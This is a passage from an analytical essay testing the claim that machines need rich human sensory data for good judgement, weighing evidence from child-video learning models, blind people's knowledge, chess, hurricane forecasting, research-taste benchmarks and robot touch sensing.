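In this formula, n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters, r is the number of pixels per picture, and the a's and b's are fitted constants. Because the three terms multiply, extra video helps a large model with sharp pictures more than a small model with blurred ones. The table gives the score of his largest model and the formula's predictions for larger ones.

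| | Hours of video | Parameters | Pixels | Score with 1% of ImageNet's labels | Score with 2% of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | about 5,000 | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Predicted, everything doubled | about 10,000 | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Predicted, everything quadrupled | about 20,000 | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

In the most favourable case, the estimate fell from thousands or millions of years to 20,000 hours, about as long as a five-year-old has been awake. The new video did not cause the drop, since the estimate with the new video was again 1 million to 100 million years when Orhan looked only at the smallest model and the lowest resolution.

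This gives premise 3 some support, since resolution was one of the things Orhan had to increase. But he didn't have to increase it by much. A 952 by 952 pixel picture has 0.9 megapixels, less than a tenth as many as an ordinary phone camera takes. On a harder test with distorted and stylised pictures, where people score 72.3 percent, his largest model scored 39 percent. The formula predicts that scaling everything up 25-fold would raise this to 70.6 percent, which would take 14 years of video and 5.7-megapixel pictures. Phones can record that too. So even if the detail matters, sensors that can capture it already exist, and the sensor half of premise 4 fails for recognising objects.

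The human-level scores are only predictions, because Orhan did not train the larger models. The estimated effect of resolution is especially uncertain. He tried just three resolutions and used the two higher ones only with the largest model, and the predictions go well beyond the range he tested.

### Learning from a child's point of view

Orhan's video came from many different people, mostly adults, whereas a child learns only from their own experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues, including Orhan, trained a model on video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1 percent of the child's waking time, with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

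The model had one neural network for pictures and another for words. Training made the representations of frames and utterances more similar if they occurred at the same moment and less similar if they did not. In the test, the model had to choose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball", so guessing would score 25 percent. It scored 61.6 percent on 22 common concepts from the child's surroundings. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7 percent on the same test.

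Vong and colleagues also trained a version of the model on the same frames and utterances, but paired them at random. It scored 26.7 percent, so the original model must have learned from what the child saw and heard at the same time. The researchers estimate that 10 to 100 natural examples are enough to learn many of the words. Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalisations.

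The model did much worse on images that didn't come from the child's video. On pictures of single objects against a white background, it scored 34.7 percent across 64 concepts, while CLIP scored 99.4 percent. Because it had trained on so little video, it recognised the family's ball much better than balls in general.

Later research has confirmed part of this result and clarified its limits. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) trained separate models on automatically transcribed recordings of three children, about 500 hours in all. The models learned to match words with objects from each child's data, and some of this learning carried over to the other children's homes. Architecture made only a modest difference, and Vong and Lake suggest that the data mattered more.

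In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, which covers grammar and both common and rare words. They trained two common kinds of vision-language model on BabyView, 863 hours of video from young children's head-mounted cameras. The two models scored 53.6 and 50.5 percent, where chance is 50 percent. The same kinds of model scored 66.5 and 61.9 percent after training on a similar number of pictures with written captions.

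The main problem was that the children often heard words for things that were not in view. When a parent says "shall we go to the park?" in the kitchen, the learner sees nothing to connect with "park", and a higher-resolution camera would not change that. Lin and colleagues measured how much better real pairs of words and pictures matched than random pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned pictures, where the words describe what is shown, scored 0.916, and the children's video scored 0.012. To check that this mismatch affected learning, they shuffled the captions. With a quarter of them shuffled, the better model's score fell only from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. With three quarters shuffled it was 61.2 percent, and with all of them shuffled it was at chance.

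Children learn to speak from this kind of experience, so it must contain the information needed to learn language in some form. Lin and colleagues suggest that models need to connect words with things seen a little earlier or later, follow people's gaze and pointing, and link language to actions. Better methods could achieve most of this from recordings, except for the link to actions, because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the child had done something else.

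### Intuitive physics at low resolution

A different method using almost the same video did much better at a different task. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of a young child's waking life. Michael Frank, the psychologist who estimated how many words children hear, is an author of both studies.

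Their model, BabyZWM, receives one complete video frame and 10 percent of another from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the second mainly add information about what has moved. After training, the researchers can extract information from the model by changing its input. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup and check which other pixels move with it in the model's prediction. This works because parts of the same object tend to move together. The model needs no labelled examples of objects.

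BabyZWM tracked motion and separated objects nearly as well as programs trained with human labels. It was more than 90 percent accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. Its pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, fewer than the ball-catcher's camera would have taken. A version that learned from 132 hours of one child's life did about as well on most tasks.

Aw and colleagues compared BabyZWM with V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting compressed descriptions instead of pixels. One short test covered intuitive physics. In it, a hand moves one or two objects, and an object might move as a whole, push another, or fall when the hand removes its support. Both models scored close to 100 percent in almost every category, but a version of V-JEPA 2 trained only on BabyView, the children's video, did not. V-JEPA 2's method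 therefore needed much more video than BabyView contains to match BabyZWM on this test, while BabyZWM used less than a thousandth as much video as the full V-JEPA 2.

The physics test was quite easy. The researchers showed the models where the hand would end up, and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was. They did not test whether the models understand that objects still exist when out of sight, which requires a memory longer than two frames, or that heavy objects behave differently from light ones. BabyZWM also doesn't learn the names of things, and its predictions blur when several outcomes are possible.

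Even so, the results suggest that a basic grasp of the physical world doesn't require enormous amounts of fine visual detail. In a separate analysis of 100 internet videos, Aw and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions improved as they revealed more of the second frame. Revealing 10 percent of the patches removed 90 percent of the error. The model could already predict most of the content of the other patches from the first frame.

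The way the model learned also mattered. It did substantially worse when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames in each pair, even though it saw the same total amount. An estimate of how much data a learner needs is therefore always specific to a method. As Orhan's two papers illustrate, the failures of present methods do not show that the data is too poor.

### People who cannot see or hear

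Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and the brain, objects to the idea that abundant sensory data explains human intelligence. He roughly estimates that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind are about as intelligent and competent as sighted people, except at tasks that directly require sight, and he thinks the same is true of deafblind people. If good judgement came mainly from the quantity of sensory data, people missing 99 percent of it should have far worse judgement.

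Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

This was surprising, because colour is the feature sighted people find easiest to describe. If blind people had simply memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known most about colour. Their mistakes suggested that they reasoned from an animal's type and habitat. This works fairly well for shape and texture, since an unfamiliar bird will almost certainly have wings and feathers, but it gives little indication of whether the bird is brown or green.

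*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern for the colours of objects. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to answer "yellow" for a banana. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations and made similar predictions about the colours of invented objects. The blind participants had missed some arbitrary facts but understood how colour relates to kinds of object.

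As in the melon example, much of the information they would have got from sight was also available from other inputs, mainly language and reasoning. Sight gives people an enormous amount of data, but much of it is redundant for judgements that don't involve looking. This is strong evidence against premise 3 as a claim about visual detail.

Blind people still have touch, hearing and movement, and no text-only model has any of these. They can feel the shape of a cup, hear a car approach, and find out what happens when they push something. It is reasonable to argue that these senses may provide what matters most and that vision mostly duplicates it. But they carry far less data than the eyes, so anyone who argues this has given up the claim that intelligence needs a huge quantity of sensory data and now claims that it needs a particular kind.

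Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words that her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Finger-spelling carries only a few bits a second, at a few letters a second and about one bit per letter. However, Keller had substantial ordinary sensory experience before her illness, perhaps a third of what a sighted four-year-old has had. People who are deafblind from birth would be a better test, but they are few, and the causes of their condition often damage the brain as well. Keller's life shows that a person can reach a high level of judgement with very little new data from the eyes and ears, but not that a learner could do without such data from the start.

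Blind and deafblind people also inherit brains that evolved in ancestors who could see and hear. Their genes may carry some information gained through other animals' sight over millions of years. But this inheritance can't be very large in bytes. Readers of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* pointed out that the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. The author replied that turning a genome into a person is a complex process that may itself add information. Even a tenfold increase would leave the inheritance much smaller than the amount of data the eyes deliver in childhood.

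AI systems benefit from human senses by learning from text that people have written, much as blind people learn about colour from conversation.

### What text leaves out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Nature Human Behaviour), measured how much of this kind of knowledge language models recover. They took about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated on many scales and asked models from OpenAI and Google for the same ratings. Some scales were about emotion or how abstract a word is. Others were about how strongly people experience the concept through each of the senses, or through actions with parts of the body such as the hands or feet.

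The models' ratings matched people's best on the scales unrelated to the senses, less well on the sensory scales, and least on those about bodily action. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on the visual scales, which suggests that the lack of visual input was part of the problem, although those models were also newer and may have been better for other reasons.

The results show a real gap, roughly where the sensing argument predicts it. But rating how much the word "pasta" involves the mouth tests whether a model associates things as people do, not whether it can diagnose a disease or find the flaw in a bridge design. A model could get the rating wrong and still give better advice than a cook about why a sauce has curdled, because people have written down the useful facts. The gap matters more for knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip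 a wet glass.

Pictures do not automatically fill the gap. Lin and colleagues tested text networks before and after training them together with a picture network. One test covered the visual properties of things, where pictures should have helped. The better text network scored 81.4 percent on the group of tests that included this one, both after training on captions alone and after training with the pictures. The captions may already have contained most of what the test required, or the training method may have been bad at passing visual knowledge to the text network. The second explanation is at least plausible, because the same method had learned little from the children's video.

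Xu and colleagues found the largest gap in bodily action, and even models that learn from video may not close it, because cameras and microphones record action only from the outside. A video of someone opening a tight jar shows the hand turning, but not how hard the fingers press or when the lid begins to give.

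## Where do machines already judge better than experts?

If limited sensing holds machines back, they should do worst in the jobs where experts take in the most sensory detail. Researchers have compared machines with experts often enough to check this. The comparisons also bear on a rival explanation from psychology, that good judgement depends much more on predictable surroundings and good feedback than on rich senses.

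### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, an expert notices a cue in a situation and uses it to recall the answer from memory. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight, and so can find a good move without calculating everything that might follow.

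Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopted Simon's definition. Gary Klein, whose fire lieutenant appears in the first section, had spent his career studying experts' successes, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his studying their errors. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They give two conditions for trusting an intuition: the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

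Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how they knew. When researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses could list the cues, including some that were new to the medical literature, and the cues became the basis of a training programme for new nurses. Cues that words can describe are probably fairly coarse, although a new nurse still has to perceive them. So even though the nurses had all their senses available at the bedside, their skill may be weaker evidence for the sensing argument than it appears.

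Detailed sensory information does not help when the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and every case seemed to confirm his intuition.

Both conditions concern information rather than brains, so they should apply to machines as well. The recognition account then predicts that machines will beat experts where the world is regular and feedback is plentiful. The sensing argument predicts that they will do so where the inputs are narrow. The two predictions differ in only half of the possible cases:

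| Input | Feedback | Recognition account predicts | Sensing argument predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Plentiful | Machines do well | Machines do well | Chess |
| Rich | Plentiful | Machines do well | Machines do badly | Hurricane forecasting |
| Narrow | Scarce | Machines do badly | Machines do well | Choosing a research question |
| Rich | Scarce | Machines do badly | Machines do badly | A fire in a skyscraper with hidden structural damage |

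Unfortunately, the middle rows also have the fewest good comparisons between machines and experts. Developers build systems where the data are already digital, and fields with neatly recorded inputs usually have recorded outcomes too.

Machines can also outperform experts because the experts judge poorly. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas made better predictions in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who were diagnosing patients from personality-test scores. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer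 for the same scores, and people often don't.

These results are old and the formulas were trivial, but I would not want to defend premise 3 without an answer to them.

 They are cases of better judgement from less input, and finer detail about the patients would not have cured the clinicians' inconsistency.

### Chess without search

Chess has the narrowest input of any case here. It has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so about 150 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Strong chess programs normally search, playing out many possible continuations before choosing a move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search to see how well a program could play on recognition alone.

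Researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates at a twentieth of a second each, or about 24 years of computing on a single processor. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

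Against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 at blitz (fast chess), which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization cannot explain this result. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively, and that they play on in lost positions where people resign. Playing on helps them because the network has trouble finishing won games. When several moves look certain to win, it can keep switching between plans, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

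The network has expert intuition but does not play at a superhuman level. Search still adds a lot. In the researchers' own tournament, Leela Chess Zero, another program, scored 2418 without search and 2858 with it. A program can also reach this level of intuition without learning from a superhuman teacher, as the network did. Leela learned by playing against itself, and even without search it was stronger than the network.

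Both accounts predict that machines can succeed at chess, so that success doesn't favor either one. It does show that a system with no senses can acquire the kind of intuition Simon had in mind, given enough feedback. A human player gets far less feedback, because losing a game does not reveal which move lost it.

### Hurricanes and food

Hurricane forecasting combines plentiful feedback with a very large input. Google DeepMind's model, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, Nature, August 2026), works on a grid of about a million points covering the globe. A referee's summary in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026) lists six atmospheric variables at each of 13 levels, plus six at the surface. That makes 84 numbers per point, or about 87 million for one snapshot of the atmosphere. The model starts from two snapshots, which hold tens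 of millions of times as much data as a chess position.

According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its cyclone model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The meteorologist Lowry (2026) compares the model with human forecasters in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Up to 6 September 2026, it predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30 percent at five days, and was about level with them on storm strength. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, supplied the figures, but he is also a co-author of the Nature paper, so this is not a fully independent check.

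The comparison is unfair to both the model and the forecasters. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the centre's forecasters have used the model's output in their official forecasts since 2025, so the model is beating people who already have its help. But the forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose, because a model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that changes gradually. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, the model's errors were much smaller than the centre's, but its early forecasts jumped around far more. Track error doesn't measure whether a forecaster knows when not to react to new information, which is also part of good judgement.

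The most relevant finding for premise 3 is that DeepMind's model predicts a storm's strength well at coarse resolution. It uses squares 28 kilometres across, which the company describes as 100 times coarser than traditional models. The eye of a typical hurricane would cover only a few of them. Meteorologists had thought that a model needed very fine detail to predict a storm's strength, because the processes that drive it take place around the core. A smaller version with 111-kilometre squares also performs well, and nobody fully understands why.

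The European weather centre's AI model predicted tropical cyclone tracks well in 2025, but it predicted their strength so badly that average figures from past storms would have been a better guide. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report that AI models persistently tend to underestimate storm strength. The centre's remedy is a small program that adjusts the finished forecast and does not require a finer picture of the atmosphere. In tests on the 2025 season, it cut the error to a third, according to Lowry.

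These models have a great many cases to learn from. DeepMind's model was trained on nearly 5,000 storms, and every forecast has a known outcome within days. The Atlantic and eastern Pacific together produce around 30 named storms a year, so a forecaster would need more than 160 years to see that many.

Someone who believes the sensing argument could reasonably reply that human senses give no advantage with hurricanes, because forecasters look at the same satellite data as the machine. A better test would be a judgement for which people have a sense that the machine lacks, and tasting food comes close. *TasteBench* (2026) compares a model with 627 untrained consumers at predicting which of two products a panel will prefer. The median consumer, after tasting both, agreed with the rest of the panel 65.0 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent for the model.

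This result is less impressive than it sounds. The tasters were not experts, and individuals agreed with one another very little, but two halves of the panel agreed 82.5 percent of the time, so it was possible to judge much better than the typical taster did. Still, being able to taste did not give the typical taster an advantage in predicting what other people would like.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

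Researchers often use "taste" to mean a feel for which ideas are worth pursuing. The LessWrong essay *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides it into strategic taste, or choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste, or choosing how to approach it. Machines and experts work from much the same text and numbers for both kinds of choice, but feedback on tactics usually arrives sooner.

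*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested tactical taste on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model proposed an experiment in words, a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it, and the model read the report and proposed the next one. Each attempt had 40 hours on one data-centre chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same rules, with the same coding agent. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

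Claude Opus 5.5, a general model from Anthropic, had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about $282 on average, compared with about $9,123 for the experts' runs. However, the 24 experts were spread over eight problems, so the best expert on each was the best of about three people. The problems also had quick and reliable scoring, which real research often lacks.

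On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models without the scoring method or the scores, telling them only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0, an older model, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. The recognition account predicts a fall like this, while the sensing argument gives no particular reason to expect one. But with only four problems, the falls were not statistically significant, and no experts tried the harder version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

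The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no truly invented component in any model's submission, but the experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this as a criticism of the models.

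Models look weaker at strategic taste. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

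The recognition account predicts this pattern for narrow inputs with scarce feedback. The pattern fits poorly with the sensing argument, since choosing a research question doesn't require touch. But *IdeaTaste* measures agreement with people rather than success. A model with better taste than the whole field would score badly on it, because its best ideas would be ones that researchers had rejected or not thought of. Researchers also sometimes disagree with one another. Anthropic built a test from AI safety researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers agree with the test's answers about 77 percent of the time.

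Developers may be able to generate the missing feedback. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) treats taste as judgement whose results appear only later. For example, clean code and hasty code can pass the same tests and differ only in how easy they are to change later. The method takes a point where an AI agent could have made either of two choices, runs both to the end, and records which turned out better. This works for software, where a program can easily replay a decision, but would be much harder for a ten-year research programme.

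### World events

Forecasting politics and economics also relies mostly on text. In a 2005 study by Philip Tetlock, experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein think the experts did poorly because the task is impossible. If so, more data or computing would not help a machine much either.

Questions that resolve within months are easier to forecast, and some people, known as superforecasters, have been consistently accurate on them. ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with language models using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

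In October 2025, the institute scored superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4.5, so machines can forecast at least this well, and the scores do not show who is ahead now. The superforecasters' lead in 2025 probably did not come from finer sensory detail, since they and the models were mostly using the same news.

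### Physics, space and long videos

Machines have failed most clearly at judgements that any child can make. In 2025, Meta released IntPhys 2, a set of videos in which some events are physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People almost always identified the possible events, while most models did no better than chance. VSI-Bench, a 2024 test, has questions about the layout of rooms filmed by someone walking through them. People scored 79 percent and the best model about 45 percent. HourVideo, also from 2024, has questions about recordings of 20 minutes to two hours made with head-mounted cameras. People scored 85 percent and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37 percent.

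Developers have since replaced the models in all three comparisons, so the scores are evidence of where machines were weak but don't measure how weak they are in December 2026. People answered from the same recordings as the machines, so the recordings contained enough detail for a nearly perfect judge, and the models did not need a sharper camera when judging.

The sensing argument could still be right about learning. People watch these videos after years of pushing, dropping and walking around things, and the models had no such experience. But BabyZWM, the model in the previous section that learned from 868 hours of low-resolution children's video, did well on a simple physics test without touching anything. So ordinary video contains at least some of this physical knowledge, and better training methods may extract more.

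### Are these just separate narrow skills?

A sceptic can accept all these successes and point out that they belong to different machines. The hurricane model cannot play chess, which is all the chess network can do. Good judgement in every field would require one system that has many such skills and can select the right one for each task.

Human experts are also better at some parts of their job than others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors who are good with unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing fraud. This only partly answers the objection, because a forecaster who predicts hail poorly can still drive, read a contract and tell that a friend is upset.

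General models are a better answer. Nobody built Opus 5.5 specifically to choose experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept their problems private so that no model could have trained on them. General models also designed the political science studies and made the forecasts in ForecastBench. They have some chess intuition too. Working from a written list of moves, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model from 2023, solved 66.5 percent of the chess puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' test. The specialised network solved 95.4 percent, so a general model of that age was considerably weaker.

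But all of these skills have text as their main input. They are strong evidence against the claim that machines can have only one kind of expert judgement at a time, but much weaker evidence against the claim that some kinds need a body. A fairer test of the second claim would be to have a general model watch the same babies as the nurse, through a camera and a microphone, while doctors record which babies turn out to be ill.

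## Does skilled physical work need a sense of touch that robots lack?

The sensing argument is most likely to hold for manual work. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks published the most detailed case that such work requires a sense of touch. The robot makers Figure and Tesla had already said they would train humanoid robots largely on video of people doing chores, but Brooks thinks video alone is the wrong data.

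### Brooks's argument

He starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language generation. In each case, engineers prepared the data heavily before any learning began, borrowing from technologies that carry sights, sounds and words to people elsewhere. Speech software typically cuts the microphone's signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs. Image software arranges pixels in a grid, much as the retina does, and its first layers look for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture, a design that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented so that words could outlast the speaker.

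Brooks argues that because nobody has been able to record and replay touch, nobody knows what a good recording of it should contain. A robot that learns from video gets no information about touch.

He then describes how much the human hand senses. Its hairless skin has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch. Some respond to gentle indentation, others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip or to stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register length and tension. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took four times as long, fumbling in the box and failing to pick up a match that had fallen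 on the table.

Brooks forecasts that profitable, minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years away. He bases this on his "third law of robotics", a rule of thumb that robots need ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they are cheap and reliable. The forecast does not depend on touch receptors, so it could be right even if touch matters very little.

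The match demonstration supports him less than it first seems to. The woman still lit the match in under half a minute without feeling in her fingertips, so fingertip touch made her faster but was not necessary. But she could feel with the rest of her hand and had handled small objects all her life, so the demonstration cannot show whether someone who had never had a sense of touch could have learned to do it.

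Touch also requires much less data than sight. If each of the 17,000 receptors sent 100 bits a second, about the most that an optic nerve fibre can carry, one hand would send 1.7 million bits a second, a fifth of the rate of a high-quality YouTube stream. Brooks's argument is about a missing kind of data, so it doesn't support the idea that machines need more data than computers can handle.

His history of speech, images and language is accurate, but three successes with carefully prepared data do not prove that the preparation has to copy human perception. Many newer image programs have dropped the layers modelled on the visual cortex. They cut a picture into patches and learn from examples how the patches relate. Experiments can test whether touch needs a special format.

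### The same task with and without touch

*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run at the Toyota Research Institute. A robot arm with a two-finger gripper learned each task by imitating about 200 demonstrations. The researchers trained one version of the control program on camera images alone and another on the same demonstrations with touch added. The touch sensors were two cheap pads on the inside of the fingers, each with a grid of 32 by 16 pressure points. For three of the tasks, the researchers also trained both versions without the wrist camera, leaving only more distant views. The study took 1,000 trials.

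| Task | No wrist camera | No wrist camera, with touch | Wrist camera | Wrist camera and touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a rigid block | not tested | not tested | 60% | 60% |
| Place a block in a tight space | not tested | not tested | 50% | 63% |
| Place a sponge without squashing it | not tested | not tested | 76% | 88% |
| Put a straw through a lid | not tested | not tested | 43% | 65% |
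| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 47% | 65% |

Touch made no difference with the rigid block, and the gains on the other two placement tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Touch helped most where the cameras could not see the contact, raising success by 60 percentage points in the opaque bag. Adding a close-up camera to the robot without touch raised its success by 18 to 28 points on the last three tasks, so the camera supplied part of the same information. Once the robot had picked up the whiteboard eraser, it finished wiping in 28 of 31 attempts with the wrist camera alone and in 39 of 42 with the camera and touch.

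How Yang and colleagues handled the touch data counts against Brooks's claim about formats. They treated each pressure grid as a small grey picture, enlarged it, and fed it to the same image network that processed the camera views. That network had been pretrained on ordinary photographs and wasn't designed for touch. A better format might well have helped more, but the robot could use touch without one. The study covered one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run per program, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other machines.

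Brooks's claim that nobody can capture and store touch is also becoming less true. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a glove that records the pressure on four areas of each fingertip 30 times a second, along with the hand's movements and the view from the wrist. The glove cannot replay the sensation to another person, but training a robot doesn't require that. The researchers recorded 1,000 human demonstrations of each of five tasks, added 150 demonstrations by a remotely controlled robot, and trained a five-fingered robot hand on both.

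One of the tasks was turning a single page of a book, the first section's example of a skill that written descriptions leave out. The others were screwing in a light bulb, flipping a stiff switch, sorting similar-looking balls by material, and moving water with a dropper. With vision alone, the robot scored 26 percent on average. Adding touch readings raised this to 42 percent. Training the program to predict what the hand would feel next, as well as what it should do, raised it to 70 percent. Each score is an average of ten trials per task and includes partial credit (turning several pages at once earns 70 percent). Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the robot hand. Even with these caveats, the improvement from prediction is interesting because Brooks had argued that robots need to learn the right thing as well as collect the right data, and changing what the program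 learned raised the score more than adding touch readings did.

A robot may also need touch only while it learns. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a program that uses touch in training and then works from cameras alone. In simulation, the program inserted a tube in 92 percent of trials. The rate dropped to 58 percent in a test with an altered camera, which suggests that a robot without touch depends heavily on a familiar view.

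### Are touch sensors too coarse?

If the argument about sensing resolution is right, robots need much finer touch sensors than they have. *TacO* (Zorin, Si et al., 2026) compared six sensors on robot grippers. In one test, the robot had to pick up a can that was either empty or full of marbles and put it down in the right place. The cans looked identical, so the robot could not see how firmly to grip. The table gives successes in 20 trials.

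| Sensor | Sensing points | Readings per second | Price | Successes without touch data | Successes with touch data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pressure pad | 1 | on demand | $5 | 10 | 10 |
| Liquid-metal pad | 6 | on demand | $5 | 10 | 15 |
| Pressure grid | 384 | 20 to 100 | $35 | 14 | 17 |
| Magnetic sensor | 5 | 100 | $35 | 17 | 18 |
| Contact microphone | 1 | 44,100 | $27 | 13 | 18 |
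| Camera behind a soft membrane | 76,800 | 60 or 120 | $965 | 19 | 16 |

The membrane sensor has as many pixels on one fingertip as the ball-catcher's camera in the first section, while a person's fingertip has about 1,000 receptors. Yet it was the only sensor with which the robot succeeded less often when it used the touch data, though the difference was three trials and could be chance. The contact microphone has no spatial resolution, but it picks up the vibrations of slipping, and it had one of the two largest gains in successes when the robot used its data. Success rates also differed between sensors before the robots used any touch data, possibly because some sensor surfaces grip better than others, so a rubbery fingertip may help as much as a sensitive one for this task.

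Simulations, where researchers can swap sensors freely, support the same conclusion. In *Tactile Genesis*, Chung, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated hand without cameras to rotate an object on its palm, move an object into a chosen position, and keep a screwdriver spinning. About 200 sensing points were enough if they covered the whole hand. In the palm task, sensors on the fingertips alone did much worse, and adding points in the same places helped far less than adding them to the palm and the lower parts of the fingers. *Which Taxels, Not How Many* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and found that taxels, or sensing points, in places that rarely make contact are no better than no touch sensing. In an experiment in Abuelsamen's survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a robot hand rotated objects without a camera, using just 16 sensors that each registered only whether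 they were in contact.

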